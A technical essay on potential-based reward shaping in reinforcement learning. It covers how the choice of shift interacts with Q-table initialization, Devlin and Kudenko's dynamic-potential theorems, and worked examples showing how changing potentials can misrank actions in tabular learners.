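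Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this in a 25 × 25 grid, where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one and V* was the potential. Agents that started at −1 or 1 failed to converge within 100,000 training steps. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly but took much longer to settle, because in rarely visited cells the correct action was tied at zero with actions they had not tried. A slightly pessimistic start removed the ties, since a correct action rises above the untried ones as soon as the agent finds it. (The paper prints this start as 0.01, but its reasoning requires −0.01.)

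An offset of 1 is large in such a grid. With γ = 0.95, as in the later grid experiments, V* is about 0.09 in the starting corner and differs by only about 0.005 between neighbouring cells there.

### Choosing the shift

Müller and Kudenko turned this dependence into a rule for choosing the shift. On a first update away from terminal states, an entry rises if r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if r + F is smaller. A useful potential should raise the entry for a step to higher potential and lower the entry for a step to lower potential. They therefore replace Φ(s) with Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), which adds b to the reward for every ordinary step, and set

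b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

The reward for an ordinary step is then F + (1 − γ)Q₀, so the entry rises exactly if F is positive. The equivalence gives a simpler description of the same rule. The matching unshaped learner starts at

Q₀ + Φ(s) − b/(1 − γ) = Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ) = Φ(s) + Q∞

The shift replaces the table's original value with Q∞. In 2006, Matignon and colleagues had recommended nearly the same starting table, which added Q∞ and an optional constant for extra exploration to a bell-shaped bump around the goal. In their maze, a bump only 0.001 high made learning much faster than starting at zero. They preferred this to reward shaping because starting values influence the agent only temporarily, whereas a reward based on distance had led it into dead ends. That objection does not apply to potential-based shaping, which would have had the same temporary effect as their bump.

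Müller and Kudenko tested the rule in a grid with γ = 0.95, a potential based on the distance to the goal, and starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, agents with the predicted b converged quickly for every starting value, and agents with any other tested b did not converge within 250,000 steps. The three successful combinations correspond to the same unshaped learner, so by the equivalence they should behave alike.

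A second version of the task gave −1 for every step, so Q∞ was −20. Agents again converged only with the predicted b, and only in some of the five runs. With a starting value of 0, the shift lowers the potentials by 20, which adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when an episode reached its limit of 250 steps, so some agents learned to return to a cell where time had once run out. Some agents with the wrong b began to improve late in training. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to optimism, since the agents' starting values were far above −20.

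The size of the last step also limits how far a designer can scale a potential. Reaching the goal should raise the Q-value being updated, and ending the episode anywhere else should lower it. If Q-values start at zero and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, every non-terminal potential must therefore lie between 0 and 1. For a different starting value Q₀, Müller and Kudenko subtract (1 − γ)Q₀ from both limits. The correct amount is Q₀, because a terminal state's value is fixed at zero and contributes no γQ₀ to the update.

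### Tests with neural networks

Müller and Kudenko then trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on two standard control tasks with γ = 0.99 and ten runs per setting. Wiewiora's proof does not cover networks, and an untrained network has no single starting value. Their untrained networks mostly produced values between −1 and 1. These are small compared with Q∞ in both tasks, so the rule reduces to roughly b = −r.

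In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and receives a reward of 1 per step for at most 500 steps. The potential was higher the closer the pole was to vertical. Agents with b at or below 0 learned faster and reached better policies than agents without shaping, while those with b above 0 scored close to zero throughout. The terminal term is a likely explanation. With b = 1, the shift lowers the potentials by 100, so dropping the pole earns an immediate extra reward of 100. A short conference version by Müller and Kudenko reports the opposite signs, but the rule gives b = −1 for this task, which supports the full paper.

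In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent receives −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed, an imperfect guide because the car must slow down whenever it changes direction. Only agents with b = 0 or b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, the predicted value, gave the best policies. Runs with well-chosen shifts had gotten stuck in the grid, but none did here. These results support the sign and rough size of the shift the rule predicts. They provide little evidence about fine adjustments, since the exact value hardly mattered in Cart Pole, and Müller and Kudenko did not try to match b to the networks' initial outputs.

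### Small changes in potential

Even a well-chosen shift leaves some shaping rewards with the wrong sign. Suppose r and Q₀ are zero, the potential is positive, and a step raises it by δ. The shaping reward is γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s), which is negative whenever

δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

The agent then receives a penalty for a small improvement. If the potential is negative, a small enough decline earns a reward, for the same reason that bumping into the wall did in the corridor. In a continuous state space, steps can change the potential by arbitrarily small amounts, so no continuous potential avoids both errors everywhere. The threshold grows with the size of the potential, which puts the errors mainly where the potential is far from zero. (Müller and Kudenko write the reverse, but their inequality for positive potentials implies this.)

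The effect is substantial in their grid, which takes 48 steps to cross. A distance-based potential scaled from 0 to 1 rises by 1/48, or about 0.021, with each correct step. With γ = 0.95, the shaping reward for a correct step turns negative once the potential exceeds about 0.4, so it is negative for more than half of the route.

The proposed remedy is to use k^Φ(s) as the potential, with k above 1. When Φ increases by δ, the shaping reward is then (γk^δ − 1)k^Φ(s), whose sign no longer depends on the state. All the main experiments used k = 32, which makes the reward positive when δ exceeds about 0.015, if γ is 0.95. Every correct step in the grid improves Φ by more than that, but smaller improvements in a continuous task would still be penalized.

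Müller and Kudenko suggest that a learner could track the smallest change in potential it encounters and adjust the base accordingly. But adjusting the base would change the potential while the table still held values learned under the old one, and those values might then be too high or too low for the new potential to guide exploration. They left that problem to future work.

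## The 2012 proof that no starting table matches a changing potential

Wiewiora's induction assumes that the potential stays fixed throughout learning. Designers rarely know a good potential in advance, so several methods had dropped that assumption before anyone worked out the consequences. The natural choice, V*, is what the agent is trying to learn. A program can estimate V* during training and use each new estimate as the potential, but the potential then changes while the agent learns from it.

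### Potentials computed during training

Marthi (2007), in *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions*, derived the potential from a simplified version of the task that treats each group of similar states as one. According to Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, the program builds a model of the simplified task from early experience and solves it exactly after a set number of episodes. It then uses the resulting values as potentials for the original states, so the potential changes once.

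Grześ and Kudenko's method changes the potential throughout training. The agent keeps two tables. It uses Sarsa to update the first, which holds the usual Q-values on a fine grid of states. The second divides the same space into larger blocks and holds one value V(z) for each block z. The potential of a state is the current value of its block. The agent updates V(z) when it moves to another block or receives a reward that counts at the coarse level. Information about the goal spreads across the coarse table in far fewer updates because there are fewer blocks.

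They tested the method on a version of Mountain Car that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand hill and −1 for reaching the left-hand one, with grids of 231 to 10,000 states. On the smallest grid, shaped agents had a total reward of about 2,500 after 10,000 episodes, compared with 1,500 for agents without shaping. On the largest, the totals after about 47,000 episodes were 7,200 with shaping and 1,500 without. These are averages over ten runs.

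Their second method was for R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment, plans with it, and assigns the highest possible value to any action it has not tried often enough. They computed the potential from a separate model, in which no walls initially block the way and every action succeeds. Whenever the agent had tried an action in some state often enough (five times in their experiment), the program recomputed the potential and then all the Q-values. In a maze, agents that revised the potential collected more reward than agents that kept the initial one.

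R-max replans from its model, so all its Q-values come from the latest potential. Sarsa and Q-learning don't replan, and their tables accumulate small corrections, many of which date from earlier potentials.

### Whether the potential has to settle first

In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) had already considered shaping rewards that change during training. In one of his methods, all potentials start at zero. When the agent reaches a subgoal, the program uses a rule supplied by the designer to determine whether the path from the previous subgoal was progress, and raises or lowers the new subgoal's potential accordingly.

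Laud warned that if a shaping reward keeps changing, it may never reinforce any one strategy consistently, and "the shaped MDP is not defined". He was less worried about rewards computed from potentials, arguing that mistakes in an early potential do no lasting harm as long as the potential eventually converges. But if every step around a cycle of subgoals counts as progress, the potentials grow forever, and he concluded that the agent could not then converge to any solution.

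That leaves out potentials that fluctuate forever within fixed limits. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) attributed to Laud the view that the potential must converge before the agent can. They had reason to doubt this because, in an earlier plan-based method by Grześ and Kudenko, the agent reached an optimal policy even though the potential was not guaranteed to converge.

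### Reading each potential on arrival

Devlin and Kudenko gave the potential a second argument, time:

F(s,t,s′,t′) = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrives in s′. The agent records a state's potential on arrival and subtracts that recorded value when it leaves, even if the potential has since changed.

Their first theorem says that this form keeps the optimal policies of the original task. As with a fixed potential, the shaping rewards along a path telescope. The terms +γΦ(s₁,t₁) and −γΦ(s₁,t₁), from the steps into and out of s₁, cancel because both contain the same reading, whatever happened to the potential before or after it. For an endless run with bounded potentials, or a run that ends with potential zero,

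shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀,t₀)

In the corridor, with potentials of 1, 2 and 3 in A, B and C and γ = 0.9, suppose B's potential jumps from 2 to 12 just before the agent gets there. Walking straight to the goal now earns shaping rewards of 9.8, −9.3 and −3. Their discounted sum is 9.8 − 8.37 − 2.43 = −1, which is −Φ(A), the same sum as before the jump.

The agent cannot change the potential it has already read in its current state. At any moment, shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from the return of every possible future and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same argument applies to each agent in a group, so Devlin and Kudenko concluded that shaping also preserves the group's Nash equilibria.

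Their derivation takes the boundary conditions for granted. Bahrpeyma restates the theorem under the same conditions as for a fixed potential and adds that the potentials must stay within fixed bounds over time. This added condition excludes the potentials that grow without limit, which Laud warned about.

### Readings taken at the wrong time

The obvious way to program shaping is to wait until the agent has reached s′, look up both potentials in the latest version of Φ, and compute F from them. If Φ has changed since the agent arrived in s, the number subtracted on departure is no longer the number added on arrival. For the state that the agent occupies after i steps, the mismatch leaves

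γⁱ [ reading on arrival − reading on departure ]

Suppose B's potential is 2 when the agent arrives and 12 when it leaves. The shaping rewards are 0.8, −9.3 and −3, and their discounted sum is −10 instead of −1. The extra term, −9, is 0.9 × (2 − 12). If B's potential instead falls from 12 to 2 during the visit, the extra term is +9.

These leftovers depend on which states the agent occupies when the potentials change, so its actions affect them. If a state's potential falls during every visit and recovers between visits, the agent can keep earning reward by returning to it, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent did by riding in circles. Replaying stored transitions after the potential has changed causes a related problem.

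Devlin and Kudenko list Grześ and Kudenko's coarse-grid method among those their theorem justifies, but the published algorithm does not quite meet the theorem's condition. When the agent moves to a new block, the algorithm updates the value of the block the agent is leaving, then subtracts the updated value when it computes the shaping reward. This lowers the shaping reward by the size of the update. For example, with all coarse values at zero and a coarse learning rate of 0.1, when the agent first reaches the goal from a neighbouring block, the value of the block it leaves rises to 0.1. The shaping reward is therefore −0.1, whereas the time-stamped form gives 0.

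The discrepancy shrinks as the coarse values settle, and there is no sign that it hurt the Mountain Car results. But the 2012 theorem covers the method only if the agent stores each state's potential when it reaches that state.

### Why the optimal policy can survive and the learner still miss it

The theorem is about returns, but a Q-learner relies on a table with one entry per state and action, and each entry pools experiences from different times. Devlin and Kudenko add that a single shaped agent will converge to the optimal policy under the standard conditions. Those conditions assume a Markov decision process, in which the reward for a given move always has the same distribution. A potential that never settles can violate this assumption.

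Neither Devlin and Kudenko nor Bahrpeyma gives an example of the failure, so here is a small one. An agent starts in S and must pass through M to reach the goal. It can go directly from S to M or detour through N. It earns a reward of 1 for entering N and another 1 for reaching the goal, and γ = 0.9, so the detour is the better choice. All potentials are zero except that of M, which is 10 on the first step of every episode and 0 from the second step on.

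An agent that takes the direct route reaches M on the first step. It earns a shaping reward of 9 on arrival and −10 on departure, and these cancel after discounting. If it takes the detour, it reaches M on the second step, and all its shaping rewards are zero. Shaping therefore leaves both returns unchanged, as the theorem requires.

The entry for leaving M has to serve both cases. Its target is 1 − 10 = −9 after a direct arrival and 1 after a detour. If a proportion p of the visits come directly, it settles at an average of 1 − 10p. The entries in S build on that average:

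| Choice in S | Original return | Shaped return | Learned Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.9 − 9p |
| Detour | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 − 8.1p |

For every p, the learned value of the direct route is at least 7.19 higher than that of the detour, so a greedy agent settles on the worse route. At p = 1, the direct route has its correct value, but the detour's value includes a deduction for a bonus that the agent never receives there.

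The shaped task has a consistent optimal policy only for an agent that can tell the first step from the second. Bahrpeyma points out that a potential that depends only on time gives a Markov decision process whose states are state-time pairs. If the learner's table had a separate entry for M at each step, it would find the right route.

So Laud's worry about an undefined task has some substance, but a potential does not always have to settle. Devlin and Kudenko's agents reached optimal policies in a maze even though the program drew a new random potential each time the agent entered a state. Each state's average potential was the same whichever route the agent took to it, and the pooled entries did not favour one action over another.

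### The proof of non-equivalence

Their second theorem concerns Wiewiora's result. As in his proof, L is the shaped learner and L′ is the learner without shaping whose table starts higher by the potential. L′ can use only the potentials that exist before learning begins, at time t₀:

Q′₀(s,a) = Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s,t₀)

Until a potential changes, the 2003 induction applies, and both tables have changed by the same amounts ΔQ. Now let the agents move from s, whose potential is still Φ(s,t₀), to s′, whose potential has changed. The error of L is

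δ = r + γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t₀) + γ max [ Q₀(s′,a′) + ΔQ(s′,a′) ] − Q₀(s,a) − ΔQ(s,a)

The potentials in the error of L′ come from its starting table, which still contains the old value for s′:

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′,t₀) − Φ(s,t₀) + γ max [ Q₀(s′,a′) + ΔQ(s′,a′) ] − Q₀(s,a) − ΔQ(s,a)

Everything cancels between them except one term:

δ − δ′ = γ [ Φ(s′,t′) − Φ(s′,t₀) ]

After both learners have multiplied their errors by α, the entry for the action taken satisfies

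Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s,t₀) − αγ [ Φ(s′,t′) − Φ(s′,t₀) ]

For every other action b in s, the old relation still holds:

Q′(s,b) = Q(s,b) + Φ(s,t₀)

A gap that is equal for all actions in a state does not affect an advantage-based policy, but this gap is unequal because only the updated action has the extra term. If α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and the potential of s′ has risen by 10, the term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5.

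The corridor gives the same figure. Let α = 0.5, let L's table start at zero, and let B's potential rise from 2 to 12 before either learner has moved. Both then step right from A to B. L has an error of 0.9 × 12 − 1 = 9.8, so its entry rises to 4.9. L′ has an error of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so its entry rises from 1 to 1.4. If the 2003 relation still held, the entry for L′ would be 4.9 + 1 = 5.9, which is 4.5 higher.

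Devlin and Kudenko say that the learners' choices diverge if the difference is large enough to reorder the actions, which is the right test for greedy choice. Both learners in the example still prefer to step right from A, so greedy versions would not yet differ there. If B's potential had fallen by 10 instead, L's entry for stepping right would be −4.1, below its 0 for stepping left, while L′ would still prefer to step right. Under softmax, the learners' probabilities differ whenever the gap between their entries is not the same for every action, even if both rank the actions in the same order. After the rise in B's potential, with a temperature of 1, L steps right from A with probability 99.3 per cent and L′ with probability 59.9 per cent.

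### Whether a different starting table could work

The algebra rules out one starting table for L′, the one filled with the potentials at t₀. Devlin and Kudenko extend the conclusion to every table, arguing that a designer may not know the future changes to the potential. This leaves open whether a designer who knew all the changes could find a table that works.

An additional argument, not in their paper, closes this gap for softmax learners. Suppose a state s has a potential that never changes, and an action a leads from s to s′, whose potential changes once, at a time known in advance. The agent may try a for the first time before the change, or it may spend time elsewhere in the environment and first try a after the change. In both cases, the entries for s and s′ still have their starting values. Whatever its starting table, a learner without shaping therefore makes the same first update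 to the entry for a in both cases. The shaped learner's two possible updates differ by αγ times the change in potential, so no single starting table can match both. Softmax turns this mismatch into different action probabilities.

The result is weaker for greedy and ε-greedy learners, because only the order of the actions matters to them. If a change in the potential is too small to alter that order in any state, their behaviour stays the same, so the original starting table still works.

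### What replaces the starting table

Once the potential changes, a learner without shaping can still reproduce the shaped learner's behaviour if someone edits its table during training. The derivation of those edits below is original, not Devlin and Kudenko's.

First suppose that the potential stays constant within phases of training and changes only between episodes. Define a table U, which is unrelated to the return that had the same letter earlier:

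U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

Here Q is the shaped learner's table and Φ is the potential of the current phase. Within a phase, the shaped learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) = r + γ max U(s′,a′) − U(s,a)

The right-hand side is the error of a Q-learner with table U and no shaping reward. The algebra up to this point is Wiewiora's.

When a new phase begins, the shaped learner's table Q stays as it is, but the potential in the definition of U is different. Every entry of U therefore moves at once:

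U_new(s,a) = U_old(s,a) + Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s)

A shaped learner whose potential changes between phases is therefore equivalent to an unshaped learner that, at the start of each phase, adds each state's change in potential to all of that state's Q-values. Wiewiora's initialization is the first of these additions. Terminal states receive no addition because their potential stays at zero.

The table below applies this to the corridor example, in which B's potential rises from 2 to 12 before the first move. When it rises, the third learner adds 10 to both of its entries for B.

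| Learner | Error on A to B | Right from A | Left from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 9.8 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Unshaped, starting table only | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Unshaped, change added to B | 9.8 | 5.9 | 1 |

The first and third learners' Q-values differ by exactly 1, the potential of A, for both actions, so the two learners will make the same choices with any advantage-based policy.

Each addition is the same for every action in a state, so it does not alter the agent's next choice, but it takes effect later, when an update compares the values of different states. For an entry the agent has never updated, the changes add up to the difference between the latest potential and the first, so the entry always equals Q₀(s,a) plus the current potential. An entry that had already reached its true value Q* is shifted away from that value by the full change, and the agent has to correct the error through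 experience.

The derivation also supports Laud's claim that an agent converges if its potential does, at least when the potential stops changing after a finite number of revisions. After the last addition to its table, the unshaped learner is an ordinary Q-learner on the original task with unusual starting values. Under the usual conditions, Q-learning converges from any starting values, so the shaped learner ends with an optimal policy.

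Marthi's method is the simplest case. If the agent keeps the Q-values it learned while the program was building the simplified model, the method is equivalent to adding Φ(s) once to the whole table after the early episodes. If the agent starts over with the finished potential, Wiewiora's theorem applies unchanged.

### Changes in the middle of a step

A potential that changes between an agent's arrival in s and its arrival in s′ needs one more term. In the 2012 form, the shaping reward combines the new potential of s′ with the old potential of s. Substituting U_new for Q + Φ_new gives an error of

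r + γ max U_new(s′,a′) − U_new(s,a) + [ Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s) ]

The equivalent unshaped learner therefore adds the change in potential to its whole table, makes its ordinary update, and then adds an extra α[Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s)] to the entry for the action it took. Only that entry gets the extra term, so the term can change how the actions in s rank. The term is zero if the potential of s stays the same, which is why it did not arise in Devlin and Kudenko's proof.

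If A's potential in the corridor also rises from 1 to 3 while the agent steps from A to B, the time-stamped shaping reward is still 0.9 × 12 − 1 = 9.8. The shaped entry is therefore still 4.9, and adding A's new potential gives 7.9. The unshaped learner first raises its entries to 3 in A and 12 in B. Its ordinary error is 0.9 × 12 − 3 = 7.8, which takes the entry for stepping right to 6.9. The further amount, 0.5 × 2 = 1, brings the entry to 7.9.

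If the designer computes both parts of F from the new potential instead, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 12 − 3 = 7.8, and the further amount disappears. The shaped learner then matches an unshaped learner that only adds the changes to its table. But the potential subtracted when the agent leaves A is now 3, while A's potential was 1 when the agent started there, so the shaping rewards no longer sum to −1. When the potential of an occupied state changes during an episode, the designer must choose between a sum that telescopes and an exact match with simple additions to the table. Both are possible if each state's potential changes only while the agent is elsewhere or between episodes.

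Grześ and Kudenko's coarse-grid algorithm uses the second option. It updates the block's value before it computes the shaping reward, so both readings come from the latest potential. This order breaks the telescoping sum, but it also makes their method exactly equivalent to a version of Sarsa that has no shaping and changes all the table entries for a block's states by the same amount whenever the block's value changes. The equivalence requires the two levels to use the same discount factor, as they did in the experiments, and terminal states to have potential zero.

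### Resetting the table and adjusting it

Devlin and Kudenko considered restoring the equivalence by having the initialized agent reset its table to the new potentials after each change. They rejected this because a reset discards everything the agent has learned, while the shaped agent keeps its experience.

Adding the change in potential avoids that loss. Suppose that after the move in the table above, B's potential falls from 12 to 2. A reset would return the entry for stepping right from A to its starting value of 1. The learner that only adds changes subtracts 10 from its entries for B and leaves that entry for A at 5.9. The shaped learner's entry stays at 4.9, so the two still differ by the starting value of 1.

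They also objected more generally that any attempt to bring in new potentials after learning has begun is "no longer strictly Q-table initialisation". That is correct, and the additions derived above do not contradict the theorem. But the additions do weaken the paper's further claim that only shaping with changing potentials can inform an agent of knowledge that has changed during learning, because a programmer with access to the table can have the same effect on a tabular learner.

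Shaping is usually the more practical way to apply a changing potential. Wiewiora recommended starting values over shaping rewards partly because a designer sets them only once. If the potential changes, the designer would have to edit the table entries of every affected state after each revision. On Grześ and Kudenko's largest grid, a new value for one block affects the entries of 20 states, and a revision of the whole potential affects those of all 10,000. With shaping, the learner needs only the potential it stored when it arrived in a state and the one it reads in the next state.

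## How a changed potential alters behaviour before convergence

The correct shaped value of each action in a state is Q*(s,a) − Φ(s), so changing the state's potential shifts all these values by the same amount and preserves their order. But the agent updates an action's table entry only when it tries that action. For a while, the table mixes values from before and after the change, and it can rank a worse action above a better one.

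### Two actions learned at different times

Suppose a state s offers two actions that both end the episode, a with a reward of 1.0 and b with a reward of 0.9. The terminal state has potential zero, so either action also earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s). While Φ(s) is 0, the agent learns the value of b, which is 0.9. Φ(s) then rises to 0.5, and through random exploration the agent learns the value of a, which is now 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

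| Action | Reward | Correct shaped value | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A greedy agent chooses b, and each try moves b's entry towards 0.4. With α = 0.5, the entry falls to 0.65, 0.525 and 0.4625, so the third try restores the correct order. With α = 0.05, this takes 32 tries. The agent loses 0.1 in reward on each try, for a total of 0.3 in the first case and 3.2 in the second.

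More generally, let D be the rise in potential since the agent learned the worse action's value, and let g be the true advantage of the better action. After n further tries of the worse action, its entry is too high by D(1 − α)ⁿ, and the agent ranks the two actions correctly once this error falls below g. The number of tries needed is roughly proportional to 1/α but grows only with the logarithm of D/g. Doubling the rise to 1.0 adds one try with α = 0.5 and 13 tries with α = 0.05.

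A learner with a fixed potential can also misrank actions, but never because of differences in potential, since all the Q-table entries for a state contain the same potential.

### Rises and falls

A shaped learner whose potential changes between episodes behaves like an unshaped learner that adds each change in a state's potential to all of that state's Q-values. A rise in potential therefore makes the Q-values too high relative to their true values, and a fall makes them too low. The effects resemble those of optimistic and pessimistic initialization, except that the changes are added to what the agent has already learned.

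After a rise, the agent therefore turns to actions it has not tried since the change. This disturbs even an agent whose values were correct. Suppose the entries for a and b are 1.0 and 0.9 when Φ(s) rises from 0 to 0.5, with α = 0.5. The greedy agent tries a, whose entry falls to 0.75. It then prefers b, whose entry falls to 0.65, and it keeps switching between the two until it has tried b three times. The same process might help an agent that had wrongly given up on an action, by making it try the action again.

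After a state's potential falls, the agent tends to stay with whichever action it tries first. With α = 0.5, if Φ(s) falls from 0.5 to 0 when the entries for actions a and b are 0.5 and 0.4, a greedy agent tries a, which raises a's entry to 0.75, and it chooses a, the better action, every time. But an ε-greedy agent may happen to try b first. This raises b's entry to 0.65, above the 0.5 for a, and further tries take it to 0.9.

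The table then holds 0.5 for a and 0.9 for b, as in the first example, but now b's entry is correct and a's is too low. Trying b changes nothing, so greedy choice preserves this misranking, although it corrects one caused by a rise in the potential. Only random exploration can correct a misranking caused by a fall. With ε = 0.1, the agent picks a at random on 5 per cent of its visits, and it needs three such tries, or about 60 visits on average. With α = 0.05, it would need 32 tries, or about 640 visits, starting from the same numbers.

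Changing Φ(s) also affects how often the agent visits s. If Φ(s) rises, the agent's next move into s raises the Q-value of that move, which draws the agent back. The attraction lasts until the agent has lowered all the inflated Q-values in s, because the update in the neighbouring state uses the largest of them. If Φ(s) falls, the agent starts to avoid s. One recovered Q-value in s would restore the state's value, but the agent rarely gets the experience to recover one while it avoids s. In one-step Q-learning, neither effect begins until the agent has entered s at least once since the change.

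### Random potentials in a maze

Devlin and Kudenko tested potentials that never settle. Their agent had to learn a 41-step route through a maze, with a reward of −1 for every step and 100 for reaching the goal. Each episode lasted at most 1,000 steps. In one condition, a state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In another, the new potential ranged from 0 to the state's distance from the goal, which on average favoured moving away from the goal. A third group of agents received no shaping. All agents used tabular Q-learning with α = 0.05 and γ = 1, and ε fell from 0.4 to 0 over the first 500 episodes.

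Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route in all three conditions, but the shaped agents took longer. Devlin and Kudenko describe the uniform potentials as the worst case because they contain no information about the maze, whereas moving away from the goal is correct in some parts of it.

The delay is unsurprising because the shaping rewards were large. A shaping reward of 50 changes an entry by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, while a wrong step typically wastes only one or two moves. Random potentials could therefore repeatedly reorder the actions in a state. They did no lasting damage because every state's potential averaged 25, whichever action the agent took there. In the biased condition, the average was half the distance to the goal, so those agents in effect had to overcome a misleading fixed potential plus noise.

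The maze was a severe test because its potentials were large and never settled. But they changed on every visit and did not depend on what the agent had learned, so the errors averaged out quickly. Potentials that change slowly or in response to the agent's learning are harder cases.

### Random potentials in a coordination game

Devlin and Kudenko's second experiment returned to the two-agent game from their 2011 paper, which they had adapted from one by Craig Boutilier. The risky state, where both agents must pick the same action, still gave a reward of 10 for a match and −10 for a mismatch, but the safe branch gave 5 instead of 9. The agents played 500 episodes in each of 100 runs, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and an ε that started at 0.3 and shrank by 1 per cent per episode.

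Agents without shaping learned to match less than 10 per cent of the time. In the 2011 version they did so 72 per cent of the time, even though matching was less rewarding there relative to the safe branch. The later agents had only 500 episodes to learn, instead of 100,000, and ε was below 0.03 by episode 250. Two agents that choose at random match half the time, so the risky state is initially worth 0 on average, compared with 5 for the safe branch. The first agent may therefore abandon the risky state before the pair has learned to coordinate.

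Each shaped agent drew its own random potentials. In one condition, these were again between 0 and 50. In a biased condition, the potential was between 35 and 50 for the mismatch state and between 0 and 15 for every other state. Moving into a mismatch therefore earned a shaping reward of at least 0.99 × 35 − 15 = 19.65, almost twice the reward for a match. Yet both groups of shaped agents learned to match more often than the unshaped agents, and none settled on a mismatch.

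Devlin and Kudenko attribute the improvement to altered exploration. This is plausible because with α = 0.5 a random potential can change a Q-value by up to 25, enough to make the first agent return to the risky state after several bad outcomes. They did not test whether unshaped agents would have done as well with more random moves, so the result does not show that potentials are a good way to get the extra exploration.

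### How a temporary difference becomes permanent

When several agents learn together, a temporary change in one agent's choices can affect the final outcome, because it alters what all of them experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) cite two studies of such effects. In a study by Wellman and Hu, the final joint policy was highly sensitive to the agents' initial beliefs. In one by Babes and colleagues, a shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

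The misranked table from the first example can have such an effect. Suppose two agents each receive 1.0 if both choose a, 0.9 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. Matching on either action is an equilibrium. The first agent has Φ(s) = 0.5, α = 0.05 and table entries of 0.5 for a and 0.9 for b. The second receives no shaping, starts with entries of zero and has α = 0.5. Both are greedy and break ties at random.

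The first agent chooses b. A mismatch has a shaped value of −0.5, but it would take seven mismatches in a row to bring b's entry below a's. The second agent chooses at random until it receives a reward, so it picks b within seven tries with probability 127/128, and from then on it keeps choosing b. The first agent's entry for b eventually falls below 0.5. The agent then tries a, gets a mismatch, and returns to b. After a few more such attempts, it always chooses b.

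If the first agent's entries had been the correct 0.5 and 0.4, it would have started with a, and the pair would have settled on a with probability at least 7/8. Acting alone, the first agent would need 32 tries to correct its table. When it has a partner, the partner adapts to its mistaken preference for b, and b then becomes the correct choice.

Agents that converge quickly have not necessarily found a good equilibrium. In the 2011 game, agents with a misleading fixed potential settled on the safe branch after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle but usually reached the better outcome.

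### Whether the difference is temporary for a single agent

Devlin and Kudenko say that, for a single agent, the altered ranking is only temporary. This is true if the potential eventually stops changing, because the agent then converges to an optimal policy. If the potential keeps changing, the outcome depends on which potentials go into each Q-value.

Each time the agent tries a in the example, the update moves a's entry towards 1.0 minus the current value of Φ(s). After many tries, the entry is close to 1.0 minus an average of the potentials at those tries. Similarly, b's entry is close to 0.9 minus an average of the potentials when the agent tried b. The table ranks a first only if a's average potential exceeds b's by less than 0.1. In the maze, the program drew potentials independently of the agent's actions, so the averages agreed in the long run.

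A slowly changing potential can make the agent misrank actions even if the potential does not depend on the agent. With a constant α of 0.05, an action's entry mostly reflects the last few dozen times it was tried. For a frequently chosen action those tries are recent, but for a rarely chosen one they may go back hundreds of visits. Suppose that Φ(s) alternates between 0 and 0.5 every 1,000 episodes and that ε = 0.1. During each low phase, about 50 random tries bring b's entry close to 0.9. After each rise, the agent chooses b roughly 30 times before the order is right again. The misranking is temporary but recurs for as long as the potential alternates. A learning rate that shrinks suitably prevents this, because each entry then averages over many phases.

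A potential that depends on the learner's Q-values can cause a permanent error. Suppose that Φ(s) is 0.5 when a has the higher Q-value and 0 when b does, and that the agent initially prefers b, whose Q-value is correct at 0.9. When the agent occasionally tries a at random, the target is 1.0, so a's Q-value gradually rises above 0.9. The potential then jumps to 0.5, which reduces the target for the next try of a to 0.5 and lowers a's Q-value again.

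When a's entry is near 0.9, a random try of a raises it by 0.1α and a greedy try lowers it by 0.4α, so about four random tries offset each greedy one. With ε = 0.1, four random tries take about 80 visits, so the agent chooses b about 94 per cent of the time, indefinitely. A smaller α does not change this, because it shrinks the rises and falls by the same factor. About one in five tries of a occurs with a potential of 0.5, so a's average potential is 0.1, which cancels its advantage over b. Yet on every visit, choosing a would earn 0.1 more than choosing b, with or without shaping.

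This rule is contrived, but published methods also use potentials that depend on the agent's history. *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) studies agents that collect flags in a maze and receive a reward of 100 for each flag when they reach the exit. A planning program lists the rooms to visit and the flags to take, and the potential rises with each step of the plan. If an agent leaves the plan, it keeps the potential of the last planned state it visited. The table records only the agent's location and the flags it holds, so two routes to the same table entry can carry different potentials.

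Some of the plans included one, two or three flags that did not exist. Over ten runs of 50,000 episodes each, agents with these plans performed suboptimally throughout, and their behaviour did not change significantly after episode 5,000. Pooling different potentials in one entry may have contributed, as may a misleading potential combined with too little exploration (ε was 0.1). The experiment cannot separate these two possible causes.

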